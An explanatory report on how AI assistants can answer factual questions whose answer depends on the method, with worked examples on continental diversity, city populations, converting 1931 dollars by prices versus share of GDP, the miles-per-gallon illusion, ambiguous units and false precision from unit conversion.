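# How AI assistants should answer questions whose correct answer depends on the method

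## Why some factual questions have several correct answers

A factual question can have several correct answers when it leaves open how to measure the thing it asks about. "Which continent is the most diverse?" is a short example. A geneticist can answer Africa. As the review *Precision oncology without borders* explains, small groups left the continent some 45,000 to 60,000 years ago with only a fraction of the human gene pool, so African populations still have the highest genetic diversity in the world. A scholar of religion can answer Asia. Tong (2026), in *Religious Diversity Around the World*, a study for the Pew Research Center, scored six world regions from 0 to 10 by how evenly their people divide among seven religious categories. The Asia-Pacific region came first with 8.7, while sub-Saharan Africa scored 5.9. Languages favour Asia too, though only just: it has the most indigenous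 languages, with Africa close behind, according to Ethnologue's *What continents have the most indigenous languages?*

The answers differ because "diverse" can mean different things, and choosing religious diversity still leaves other choices to make. Tong concedes that many countries' scores would change if the seven categories were split further. Pakistan would score higher if its Islamic sects were counted separately, as would the United States if its Christian denominations were, but there is no agreed way to split them. Pew's regions also don't exactly match the continents, since its Asia-Pacific region includes Australia and excludes the Middle East.

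A factual question is method-dependent when two or more defensible methods give different answers. The method is whatever is used to get from the question to an answer, which may be an index, a unit, a definition, a data source or an estimation procedure. A statistical yearbook prints the definition beside the figure. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude also has to choose a method when asked the same question, but its reply may not say which one it used.

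*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026), the source of the continent question, sorts questions by whether the wording contains enough detail to answer and whether the valid answers form a finite set. "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" and "Write a poem about AI" are both well specified, but the first has a short list of answers and the second has endlessly many. "Why do people lie?" is underspecified and also has endlessly many answers. Like most method-dependent questions, the continent question is underspecified but has only a handful of possible answers. Such questions are unusually easy to handle because an assistant could, in principle, give every answer that matters.

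Underspecified questions are common, though nobody has a good count of the method-dependent ones. Kirsten and colleagues had a language model label 500 short English questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and it marked more than 75% as underspecified. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, ran a classifier over four standard sets of test questions and got shares from 16% to 53%. These shares are rough, because the classifier matched expert labels only 77% of the time, and they include questions that are underspecified for reasons other than method. The question in that paper's title, for example, leaves open which championship, which year and what counts as rich, and only the last is a matter of method.

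### Open methods, measurement error, ignorance and values

Doubt about which method to use is easy to confuse with other kinds of doubt, as with the question "What is the world's largest city?" The United Nations ranked Tokyo first and Jakarta 33rd in 2018, according to Axios' *This "megacity" has overtaken Tokyo to become the world's largest city* (2025). The UN's 2025 edition ranks Jakarta first, with 41.9 million people to Tokyo's 33.4 million, according to figures reproduced by Destatis, Germany's statistical office. Cities do not outgrow 32 others in seven years, so most of Jakarta's rise must come from where the UN draws the boundary. UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) uses a harmonised definition that counts as a city any area with at least 1,500 inhabitants per square kilometre and at least 50,000 in total, regardless of official city limits. Whether to use that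 definition or a national one is a choice of method.

Uncertainty within one method is a different problem from disagreement between methods. A poll of 1,000 people that puts a party at 40% could easily be three points out because of sampling error, even though everyone agrees on what the poll measures. The UN's city figures also contain errors, because the statisticians use satellite images of buildings to help spread census counts over a grid, and for most countries the newest usable population data date from between 2010 and 2014. An assistant can convey this kind of uncertainty well with a range or a rounded number, but adding a second definition of "city" wouldn't show how far off the figure might be.

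An assistant may also answer "Tokyo" because it has never come across the 2025 edition, in which case it is out of date. An assistant working from an older definition would give the same one-word reply, so the user cannot tell which has happened.

Researchers try to distinguish ambiguity in a question from a model's lack of knowledge by supplying the missing detail and seeing what changes. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification reduced a model's uncertainty most when the question was ambiguous and least when the model lacked knowledge. Huang and colleagues added the missing detail to underspecified questions, and GPT-4o's score on one set rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The model that rewrote the questions had seen the expected answers, so the gain is an upper bound, but much of what had looked like a lack of knowledge was due to missing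 detail in the questions.

A question can also seem to have only one correct answer because the model lacks information about the others. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes a model that has information about only one film that fits a question, one from 2016, and so can name only Scarlett Johansson. That model has no choice to disclose, unlike a model that picks one of several valid answers available to it.

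Disagreement about values is also a separate matter. People who accept every figure in the UN's tables would still disagree about whether Indonesia should limit the growth of Jakarta. Values influence the choice of method, since people tend to measure what they care about, but once someone has chosen the method, the answer is a matter of fact.

### Four ways to reply

An assistant that faces a method-dependent question has four basic options.

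| Response | Reply to "Which continent is the most diverse?" |
|---|---|
| Silent default | "Africa is the most diverse continent." |
| Stated default | "Africa, going by the genetic diversity of its people." |
| Labelled alternatives | "Africa by genetic diversity. Asia by religion and, narrowly, by number of languages." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean diversity of genes, religions, languages or something else?" |

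None of the replies in the table is false, but they differ in the burden they place on the user and in what they let the user notice. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, weigh several of these burdens. A clarifying question adds a round to the conversation, and a long answer that combines all the interpretations tends to be wordy and hard to use. They prefer a list that pairs each interpretation with its answer, but suggest that asking may work better if the list would exceed about five pairs.

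A difference between methods is material if it is large enough to change what the user would conclude or do. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the difference may not be material. The question "What is the tallest building in the world?" may get the same answer whether height is measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. The two methods can still give different answers if the user then asks how tall the building is. Whether a difference is material also depends on who is asking. Someone settling a bet about continents may not mind which measure the assistant used, but a researcher choosing populations for a genetic study will.

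When an answer depends on the method, naming the method helps the user more than adding caveats. A hedge is a word or sentence that weakens a claim, such as "roughly" or "estimates vary", and it suits measurement error. But a user who reads "Africa is arguably the most diverse continent" won't learn that measuring diversity by religion would give a different answer. Overhedging means adding caveats that, even if true, don't help the user judge or use the answer, such as "diversity is a complex concept".

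False precision, the opposite fault, means giving a figure with more digits or more certainty than its method supports, such as Jakarta's population to the last inhabitant. The economist Charles Manski calls a related habit in policy analysis "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions and estimates that rest on unsupported assumptions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists varieties of incredible certitude, including "dueling certitudes", which are contradictory predictions from different assumptions. Two assistants with different unstated defaults can produce something very similar when one confidently answers "Africa" and the other, just as confidently, answers "Asia".

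### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is the usual standard for judging how well a model represents its own uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers have several formulas for measuring calibration, but none of them would solve the continent problem, because a model can give every figure with full confidence and still not identify which one the user needs.

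Nahum and colleagues set out the reason mathematically. They start from a measure of the doubt that comes from the question itself:

H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, c)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer Y, given the question x. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once a clarification c has fixed the meaning. Suppose that half the people who ask about the most diverse continent mean genes and half mean religion, and that the model is sure of both answers. Its uncertainty is one bit before clarification, the same as for a coin toss, and zero afterwards. All of the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the question, so knowing more about Africa or Asia would not reduce it. Nahum and colleagues prove that when every reading has one certain answer and no two readings share an answer, the uncertainty about the answer equals the uncertainty about which reading is meant.

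A model that answers "Africa" could justifiably report something like 99% confidence that its claim about genes is true, or 50% confidence that the user was asking about genes. The user wouldn't learn from either number that religion gives a different answer, and the 50% might mislead by suggesting that the model is unsure of its facts. Nahum and colleagues argue that the remedies differ too. When a question is ambiguous, the model should ask for clarification or hold back from answering, and when it lacks knowledge, it should hedge or search. The two cases remain hard to tell apart. The researchers' best detector ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

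Something similar happens with long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write long reports. When the researchers removed or blurred details in fully specified questions, such as the period, the place or a technical term, the reports did significantly less well at providing what the full question had asked for. Yet in the two agents whose citations could be checked, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before. The agents had still written sound reports, but on a somewhat different question.

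### One figure or a disclosed choice

People disagree about how much of this an assistant should show the user. Those who favor giving a single figure argue that someone who asks for a number usually wants just one, and that one reading is often so much likelier than the rest that mentioning the others would be silly. Nahum and colleagues give the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which could in theory refer to Canadian or Australian money. Kirsten and colleagues mainly criticize models that keep giving the same narrow set of answers, but they accept that a canonical or concise answer is appropriate in many settings.

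Some evidence suggests that asking can also make conversations worse. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 converse with simulated users who each had one meaning in mind. On a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, telling the model to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and the share of conversations without any misstep fell from 32% to 25%. On a chart-drawing task, the same instruction raised that share from 20% to 30%. A more carefully written prompt beat both the baseline and this instruction on every task, so part of the problem was that the model asked poorly.

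The argument for disclosure is that choosing a method without saying so misleads the user even when the figure is right. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) argue that a single best guess relies on hidden assumptions about what the user meant, and that the resulting errors can affect later decisions. They tested ten models, all since superseded. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly flagged the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time, though they also flagged many clear questions. When simply asked to answer, the models typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked clarifying questions most often did so only about 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the models rarely asked for clarification, but weaker evidence that they didn't disclose their choices, because Su and Cardie sorted replies into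 answers, refusals and clarifying questions, and an answer that named its method would have counted as a plain answer.

Kirsten and colleagues also worry that a default that serves each user well enough can still narrow what a whole population hears about. When they asked Llama 4 a hundred times for a short article about a well-known physicist, it wrote about Stephen Hawking every time. Similarly, if an assistant gave millions of people the same default measure of diversity, they could come to think it was the only one.

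The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Dutta and colleagues measured the downsides of asking the user a question, and an assistant can state a default without asking one. It still gives a single figure and adds a few words to state the default. Those words take some attention to read, and whether they are worth including depends on how likely the default is to differ from what the user meant and how much harm that would do. Dutta and colleagues give the example of "seniority", which could mean age, rank or date of joining. A manager who gets a chart of performance "by seniority (years since joining)" can object immediately if they meant rank. Without the parenthesis, the manager would have no reason to object, because the chart would look just as finished.

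## What an old sum of money is worth today

The Empire State Building cost about $41 million in 1931. MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* gives two correct values for that sum in 2009 dollars, $491 million and $7.6 billion, the second more than 15 times the first. Someone who asks an assistant what the sum is in today's money probably expects one number.

A non-profit foundation of economic historians runs MeasuringWorth, a free website. The site's founder, the economist Samuel Williamson, had earlier set up another site with a form called "Ask the Professor". Most people who used the form asked something like what a farm their grandfather sold for $2,000 in 1927 would be worth today. Williamson thought most online inflation calculators gave misleading answers to such questions, so in 2002 he built a tool that gave five answers. MeasuringWorth's position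 is still that there is "no one correct answer".

### Where the two figures come from

Both figures are based on gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. The $491 million figure uses the GDP deflator, an index of the prices of that output, from groceries to machinery to government services. Statisticians calculate it by dividing GDP at current prices by GDP at constant prices. To convert an old sum, you multiply it by the later year's deflator and divide by the earlier year's.

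The $7.6 billion figure is the same share of 2009 GDP as the building's cost was of 1931 GDP.

Official series now run to 2025, so anyone can update both figures. The results below are fresh arithmetic from those series, and MeasuringWorth did not publish them. The deflator stood at 7.587 in 1931 and 128.986 in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*, a table from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis:

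$41 million × (128.986 ÷ 7.587) = $41 million × 17.0 = $697 million

For the share of the economy, DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* lists a GDP of $77.391 billion for 1931, and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)* gives $30,762 billion for 2025:

$41 million ÷ $77.391 billion = 0.053%

0.053% × $30,762 billion = $16.3 billion

These results will shift a little as the data change. In its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, announced that it would release revisions to data from 2021 onward on September 30, 2026. The FRED figures used here predate that release, but "about $16 billion" would still be the right rounding unless the revisions raised 2025 GDP by more than 1%. Older revisions probably also explain why the deflator series above gives $479 million for 2009 and not the site's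 $491 million. The difference is about 2.5%, far smaller than the gap between the two methods.

The gap has also grown, from a factor of 15 in 2009 to a factor of 23 in 2025. GDP rises when prices rise and when the country produces more, so its growth since 1931 splits into two parts:

growth in GDP = growth in prices × growth in output

397.5 ≈ 17.0 × 23.4

The $697 million figure adjusts only for inflation. The $16.3 billion figure also adjusts for growth in the economy, which now produces 23 times as much as it did in 1931. The building cost about 1/1,900 of that year's national output, and the same share of output today is $16.3 billion.

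Both figures only convert the 1931 payment into today's money. They don't estimate what it would cost to build the same tower now, or what a buyer would pay for it. Those estimates would require data on construction costs or the Manhattan property market.

### What each measure compares

Prices and GDP are the two ends of a longer list of measures. In *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, Officer and Williamson converted three sums from 1931 into 2011 dollars using seven indexes.

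| Index | Loaf of bread (7.7 cents) | Accountant's salary ($2,250) | Empire State Building ($41 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator | $0.92 | $27,800 | $507 million |
| Consumer prices | $1.14 | $33,200 | $606 million |
| Average household spending (to 2010) | $2.36 | $68,900 | $1.26 billion |
| Unskilled wage | $3.22 | $94,200 | $1.72 billion |
| Production workers' pay | $4.03 | $118,000 | $2.15 billion |
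| GDP per head | $6.04 | $177,000 | $3.22 billion |
| GDP | $15.20 | $444,000 | $8.09 billion |

Each index multiplies all three sums by the same factor, about 15 for consumer prices and nearly 200 for GDP, whether the sum paid for a loaf or a skyscraper. The person doing the conversion therefore has to decide which row makes sense.

The consumer price index suits questions about what money could buy, because it follows the cost of things households pay for, such as food, housing and clothes. It is a poor match for steel and elevators, so Officer and Williamson prefer the GDP deflator for business and government investment. Here the choice between the two price indexes matters less than the choice between a price index and another kind of measure. The two indexes give results for the building that differ by about 20%, while the highest figure in its column is 16 times the lowest.

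Average household spending rises faster than prices because households also buy more than they used to. It suits questions about how much of a family's budget something took up. The index compares households rather than individuals, though, and households have shrunk. Williamson and Cain, in *Defining Measures of Worth*, put the average US household at three and a half people a century ago and 2.4 in 2021.

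Adjusting a price by wages compares how long people had to work to pay it. The $3.22 in the bread column means that an unskilled worker in 1931 had to work as long to buy a loaf as an unskilled worker in 2011 had to work to earn $3.22. GDP per head gives a similar comparison based on a broader measure of income, which includes profits and rents as well as wages. Officer and Williamson use it to compare people's economic status. In their example, the accountant of 1931 could have joined the same country club as someone earning over $170,000 in 2011.

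Share of GDP measures how large something was relative to the whole economy. It gives a higher figure than the per-head method only because the population has grown. Dividing $8.09 billion by $3.22 billion gives 2.5, the ratio of the US population in 2011 to that in 1931. The smaller figure therefore better answers how much the building cost the average American. Officer and Williamson recommend the larger one for showing how important the building was compared with other projects in New York, but it seems poorly suited to that, because the calculation measures the project against the national economy and includes nothing about New York.

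### How the thing valued changes the measure

The choice of measure can matter even for a small purchase, such as a gallon of gasoline, which cost 34 cents on average in 1968. MeasuringWorth converts that to $2.10 in 2009 dollars by consumer prices and $3.48 by GDP per head. If a driver paid $2.80 a gallon in 2009, gasoline would have become more expensive since 1968 compared with other things people buy, but cheaper compared with what they earn. An assistant asked whether gasoline "used to be cheaper" could therefore correctly answer yes or no, depending on the measure.

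The answer also depends on the method over shorter periods. Williamson and Cain compare the price of gasoline in December 2001, $1.09 a gallon, with the price in June 2022, $4.93. The pump price rose 4.5-fold, or 2.7-fold after adjustment for consumer prices. The time an unskilled worker had to work to buy ten gallons rose 1.9-fold, from 56 minutes to an hour and 47 minutes. All three calculations show that gasoline became harder to afford, so any of them would do for a user who only wants to know the direction, but the choice matters to one who wants to know how much harder.

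The right way to convert an old salary depends on what the user wants to know. Williamson and Cain use consumer prices to convert the accountant's $2,250 to $40,000 in 2021 dollars. They point out that the median accountant earned $77,250 in 2021, and call the $40,000 a significant underestimate. It is too low as an estimate of what a comparable job pays now, but it is a fair estimate of what the accountant could buy. The two figures differ mainly because accountants' pay has risen faster than prices. Williamson and Cain's other measures range from $95,000, based on household spending, to more than $668,000, based on share of GDP, which is almost nine times what the median accountant earned in 2021. Given that range, they suggest reporting more than one measure.

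Great fortunes are the hardest case for a price index. The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller was worth $1.4 billion when he died in 1937, or about 1.5% of that year's GDP. MeasuringWorth calculates that the same share of the 2009 economy was $215 billion, and compares this with the $62 billion that the investor Warren Buffett reportedly had at the time. By that measure, Rockefeller was about three and a half times as rich. With the GDP deflator, however, his fortune is only about $17 billion in 2009 dollars, roughly a quarter of Buffett's. For 2025, the deflator gives $24 billion and the share of GDP gives $463 billion. The $17 billion figure and both 2025 figures are new calculations from the official series.

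MeasuringWorth prefers the share of GDP here because either man could buy anything on sale in his time, so the price of a basket of goods is nearly irrelevant. They differed in how much of the economy each could command. That argument is convincing for questions about power but less so for questions about comfort. Rockefeller could not have bought an antibiotic for an infection that a doctor now treats for a few dollars, and no index in the table accounts for that difference.

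### When consumer prices make a good default

If an assistant had to use one measure for everything, consumer prices would probably be the best choice. People already know this method as "adjusting for inflation", and the numbers come from a government agency. *Consumer Price Index* (2026), the monthly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes an index that covers the spending of over 90% of the population and draws on prices from about 22,000 shops and other businesses. Many union contracts and pension plans use it to adjust payments.

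The results are also easy to reproduce. BLS treats the main index as final on release, so two people who convert the same sum between the same two months should get the same answer, even years apart. Answers based on GDP can change because the figures are revised, as shown above. The overall index is missing for October 2025 because BLS collected no survey data that month after government funding lapsed.

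Economists also have a more principled defence of the consumer price index. *Measuring Worth is Better Without the CPI*, a conference draft by Williamson, recounts how the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* rejected an earlier version on a referee's advice. The referee argued that the index answers a well-defined question, how much more money a person would need to buy the same things at later prices, and that the alternatives do not. This is partly right. "Economic power" is a loose name for a share of GDP, and nobody has shown that a person with 1.5% of the economy in 1937 had the influence of a person with 1.5% of it today. But minutes of work per gallon is as well defined as anything in the price index, and the index's precision is of little use to someone who wasn't asking about the cost of buying the same things.

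The default's reliability depends on how old the sum is. The next table converts $100 from each of four years to 2025 dollars, again using new calculations from the FRED and DBnomics series. It uses the GDP deflator as a proxy for general prices.

| Year of the $100 | By prices (deflator) | By share of GDP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $103 | $105 | 1.02 |
| 2021 | $117 | $130 | 1.1 |
| 1962 | $814 | $5,090 | 6.3 |
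| 1931 | $1,700 | $39,700 | 23 |

For a sum from last year, the choice of method hardly matters, and an assistant could leave it out without misleading anyone. For a sum from 2021, the methods differ by about 11%, which matters in a pay negotiation but not in casual conversation. For sums from before most living people were born, the choice of method largely determines the answer. Williamson and Cain found that for a sum from 1800, the highest result can be 2,000 times the lowest. A price index also becomes harder to interpret over such long periods because the basket of goods changes. Much of what a household pays for today, such as cars and electricity, was not on sale in 1800.

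The type of item matters as much as the date. Consumer prices work well for bread, a restaurant meal or a train ticket, because the basket of goods and services used to measure them contains similar things. For a salary, they correctly answer one common question but not another. For a canal, a war or a fortune, they compare the sum with the cost of a household's shopping, which is seldom what the user has in mind. A reasonable rule would be to use consumer prices without much comment for recent sums and everyday purchases, and to take more care with older sums and items less like everyday purchases.

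### Inferring the measure from the conversation

MeasuringWorth's newer tool, *Purchasing Power Today of a US Dollar Transaction in the Past*, gives several answers at once. The user enters an amount and a year, and the tool returns results for four contexts: a consumer purchase, earnings, wealth, and a large project or event such as a skyscraper or an earthquake. It has to cover all four because the user doesn't specify whether a sum such as $2,000 was a salary or the price of a farm.

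An assistant can usually tell from the question what kind of thing the sum paid for. A user who asks about the Empire State Building means a project, and one who asks about bread means a purchase. The assistant can then skip the other three contexts without asking the user.

Knowing the type of item still doesn't settle the method. Officer and Williamson list four possible measures each for a purchase, for income or wealth, and for a project. To choose among them, an assistant needs some idea of why the user is asking, which is often clear from earlier messages. A user who has been asking how families got by in the Depression probably wants the price of bread in relation to wages, while one writing a shop scene for a novel set in 1931 probably wants consumer prices. Williamson's draft mentions lawyers who write to the site to settle old claims, some based on eighteenth-century treaties, and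 NASA historians who want to know the relative cost of a Saturn rocket. The lawyers might need every step of the calculation, while the historians would probably care more about how much of the nation's resources the rocket took.

Such inferences will sometimes be wrong, so the assistant should name the measure even when the choice seems obvious. Officer and Williamson give the example of a great-grandfather's estate of $1,000 in 1900. If the user leaves out the estate and asks only what $1,000 from 1900 is worth, the assistant has as little context as the website does. It could give the consumer-price figure, label it as such, and add that a comparison with wages or the size of the economy would give a much larger one. That seems better than opening with a question, since many people would be content with the first figure.

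A good answer about the Empire State Building might read: "The $41 million it cost in 1931 is about $700 million in 2025 dollars, adjusted for the general rise in US prices. The same share of the US economy in 2025 would be about $16 billion, which gives a better idea of how big a project it was."

An answer about the bread might read: "A one-pound loaf of white bread cost about 7.7 cents in 1931, or about $1.70 in today's money, based on US consumer prices." The $1.70 is also this report's own calculation. The consumer price index averaged about 15.2 in 1931, and BLS put it at 337.5 for October 2026, so prices have risen about 22-fold.

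The bread answer gives one figure because most people who ask about an old loaf want to know what the coins would be worth in a shop today. The methods differ widely for bread too, and in the 2011 results the loaf was more than five times as expensive when measured by GDP per head as by consumer prices. But the other figures would mainly distract from what the person wants to know. A share of GDP would mean almost nothing for a single loaf, as Officer and Williamson acknowledge about their own figure of $15.20.

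A user who asks about the building may well want to adjust for inflation or to know how big an undertaking it was, and the wording of the question fits either. At $700 million the tower looks like a bargain, but at $16 billion it looks like one of the largest private projects a country could attempt. The $16 billion figure especially needs a label, because a user who reads "$16 billion in today's money" without one will assume it has been adjusted for inflation.

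## Units that change what a reader concludes

Unlike the $700 million and $16 billion figures for the Empire State Building, miles per gallon (mpg) and gallons per mile measure the same thing. Each is the reciprocal of the other, so readers can convert between them exactly. Yet people who see fuel economy in mpg often misjudge which car to replace.

Suppose a household drives each of its two cars 10,000 miles a year. It can replace a 10-mpg pickup with a 20-mpg one, or a 25-mpg sedan with a 50-mpg hybrid. Fuel use is distance divided by miles per gallon:

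10,000 ÷ 10 − 10,000 ÷ 20 = 1,000 − 500 = 500 gallons saved

10,000 ÷ 25 − 10,000 ÷ 50 = 400 − 200 = 200 gallons saved

Over the same distance, replacing a 10-mpg pickup with a 20-mpg one saves more fuel than replacing a 25-mpg car with a 50-mpg hybrid. Both replacements halve fuel use, but the old pickup burns far more to begin with. The hybrid looks like the bigger improvement because it adds 25 miles per gallon and the new pickup adds only 10. The example comes from Richard Larrick of Duke University's business school, quoted in Duke Today (2008).

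Averaging mpg figures misleads for the same reason. Someone who drives 100 miles at 10 mpg and another 100 at 50 mpg uses 12 gallons for 200 miles. That is under 17 mpg, although the average of 10 and 50 is 30.

### How people choose with each unit

Larrick and his colleague Jack Soll tested people's intuitions in three experiments, published in *Science* in 2008. In the first, 77 college students ranked five car replacements by how much fuel each would save over 10,000 miles. Sixty percent ranked them by the gain in miles per gallon, and only 1% by the actual fuel saved. On average, the students ranked going from 34 to 50 mpg first, although it saves 94 gallons and going from 18 to 28 mpg saves 198.

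In the second experiment, 74 students said what they would pay for cars that differed only in their engines, given that a 15-mpg version cost $20,000. Their offers rose in roughly a straight line with miles per gallon. Compared with the value of the fuel saved, they offered too little for the 19- and 25-mpg cars and too much for the 55-mpg car.

The third experiment is the most useful for deciding what an assistant should say, because it tested a remedy. Larrick and Soll asked 171 people, recruited online and aged 18 to 75, to help a town cut its fuel use. The town had 100 cars that got 15 mpg and 100 that got 34 mpg, and it drove each one 10,000 miles a year. It could upgrade the first group to 19 mpg, saving 14,035 gallons a year, or the second to 44 mpg, saving 6,684. Of the 78 people who saw only miles per gallon, 75% chose the upgrade that saved less fuel. The other 93 also saw gallons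 per 100 miles, and 36% of them made the same mistake.

Duke Today reported that the gallons figure corrected people's mistaken impressions. That overstates the result, because more than a third still made the mistake. People had to subtract 5.26 from 6.67 and 2.27 from 2.94, then compare the results. An assistant can do the subtraction and give the gallons saved.

People with experience of vehicles can also get this wrong. Streetsblog USA (2010) describes a University of California, Davis, study in which nearly 40% of transportation professionals answered a similar question incorrectly.

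These experiments all gave participants the distances the cars would travel, and the right answer can change if those distances differ. If the household above drove the sedan 30,000 miles a year and the pickup still only 10,000, replacing the sedan would save 600 gallons and replacing the pickup 500. Gallons per 100 miles alone wouldn't show this. An assistant that doesn't know how far each car is driven should state the distances it assumes.

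The US fuel economy label now shows both miles per gallon and gallons per 100 miles. The Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Text Version of the Gasoline Label* uses the term "MPG illusion" and gives an example. Over 1,000 miles, going from 10 to 15 mpg saves about 33 gallons, while going from 30 to 35 saves only about 5. *Gasoline Vehicles*, a guide on the government's fuel economy website, warns that miles per gallon can mislead people who compare improvements.

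The label still gives the most space to miles per gallon, with the gallons figure in smaller type below. EPA's guide to the label says the combined city and highway mileage is the most prominent figure so that buyers can compare vehicles quickly. About ten years after the gallons figure was introduced, the trade publication Battery Technology wrote that nobody had noticed it. That is a journalist's impression, not a survey finding, but it is a reasonable warning about putting the more useful unit second.

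Miles per gallon is the better unit for some questions. A driver with 3 gallons left in a 25-mpg car can multiply the two numbers to see that the car can go another 75 miles. Miles per gallon also ranks cars correctly, since a car with a higher figure always uses less fuel over the same distance. But it can mislead people who use it to judge how much fuel a change would save.

### Units that only need naming

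"Miles per gallon" has two meanings, because a British gallon is about 20% larger than an American one. This problem is simpler than the MPG illusion, because the reader only has to know which gallon the figure uses, not look at the figure differently. Several other common words are ambiguous in the same way.

| Word | One meaning | Another meaning | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallon | 3.785 liters (US) | 4.546 liters (British) | 20% |
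| Ton | 907 kg (US short ton) | 1,000 kg (metric ton) | 10% |
| Calorie | Heat that warms a gram of water by 1 °C | 1,000 times as much (food calorie) | 1,000-fold |
| Billion | A thousand million (modern English) | A million million (German *Billion*, Spanish *billón*) | 1,000-fold |

A car listed at 50 mpg in a British review gets about 42 mpg in US units. An American who read the 50 as US mpg would expect to use 200 US gallons over 10,000 miles but would use 240. That difference could easily reverse a close comparison between two cars.

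Larger errors are often easier to catch. Germany's economy produces more than 4 *Billionen* euros a year, which in English is 4 trillion. An assistant that mistranslated this as "4 billion" would notice the error if it divided by the population, because the result would be only about €50 of output per resident a year. A 10% error from confusing two kinds of ton still gives a plausible number, so people are unlikely to question it.

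The user's country often settles which unit they mean. Someone in Manchester who asks about a car's fuel economy almost certainly wants British gallons. The subject can also settle it. "Calories" in a question about a snack bar means food calories, but a chemistry student who asks how many calories it takes to warm 100 grams of water by 10 °C expects the answer 1,000, not 1. The "ton" in a "two-ton" air conditioner is a unit of cooling power, about 3.5 kilowatts, rather than weight.

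An American who asks how many tons of carbon dioxide a country emits may be thinking of 2,000-pound tons, while international statistics use metric tons. Converting the figure would make it harder to check against the source. The assistant can prevent the error by writing "metric tons", so a clarifying question would waste the user's time.

An assistant should ask which unit the user means when the context doesn't make it clear and the difference matters. If a user pastes in a column headed "fuel, gal" from a company with depots in Britain and the United States, the assistant can't tell which gallon it means, and choosing the wrong one would make every total wrong by about 20%.

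### How conversion adds false precision

Converting a rounded number can make it look more exact than it is. The usual figure for normal body temperature, 37 °C, is a familiar example:

37 × 9/5 + 32 = 98.6 °F

A temperature given as 37 °C to the nearest degree could be anything from 36.5 to 37.5 °C, or 97.7 to 99.5 °F. Converting it to 98.6 °F is arithmetically correct but makes it seem accurate to a tenth of a degree. The implied range shrinks from 1.8 °F to 0.1 °F, though nobody has measured the temperature more carefully. A parent who reads 98.9 °F on a thermometer may conclude that a child is a little warm, even though that is 37.2 °C, which rounds to 37.

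When converting units, an assistant should usually round the result to about the precision of the original. "About 10 miles away" should become "about 16 km", not "16.09 km". For body temperature, an assistant could write "around 98 to 99 °F", or give the familiar 98.6 °F and add that healthy people vary around it.

Before rounding a converted number, an assistant needs to know whether the original is an estimate or a limit someone set, because a limit is exact even when it is a round number. If a clinic tells parents to call when a child's temperature reaches 38 °C, the assistant should convert that to 100.4 °F. Rounding to 100 would lead some parents to call too early, and rounding to 101 would make others wait too long. The same goes for doses, legal limits and sums owed.

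### What readers infer from extra digits

Several experiments suggest that readers use extra digits to judge the speaker, which makes false precision matter more. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two such experiments in 2014. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and rated people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" as more confident than those who gave answers such as "2,600 miles". In the second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed prices with suggestions from an audience, then chose whose advice to take in later rounds. They preferred advisers who gave figures like $63 to those who gave figures like $60. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could exploit this, since the extra digit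 shows confidence but not expertise.

The choice of unit can change how precise an estimate seems. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) told 90 students how long a construction project would take and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The students marked a window of 140 days when the estimate was "1 year", 105 days when it was "12 months" and 84 days when it was "52 weeks".

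The effect extended to choices. Another 84 people imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike through difficult terrain. When the descriptions gave battery life in minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, which lasted "up to 120 minutes", over one that lasted "up to 180 minutes". When the descriptions used hours, 26% chose the cheaper device. The battery lives were the same in both versions, so an assistant that changed hours to minutes could lead more people to accept a small safety margin.

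Zhang and Schwarz argue that this happens because listeners assume a cooperative speaker won't be more exact than their knowledge allows. If so, the effect should disappear when the speaker seems poorly informed. In a study testing this, 128 people read about the launch of a new car. When the news came from the manufacturer's head of research, people expected a possible delay to last 17.6 months if the launch was "2 years" away but 9.6 months if it was "104 weeks" away. When the news came from a rumor on a fan website, the unit made no significant difference.

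Listeners have some reason to assume that when a person gives a more precise number, it is more accurate. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analyzed estimates that people gave under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people. Software can print six decimal places as easily as one, so the number of digits it prints doesn't indicate how accurate the figure is.

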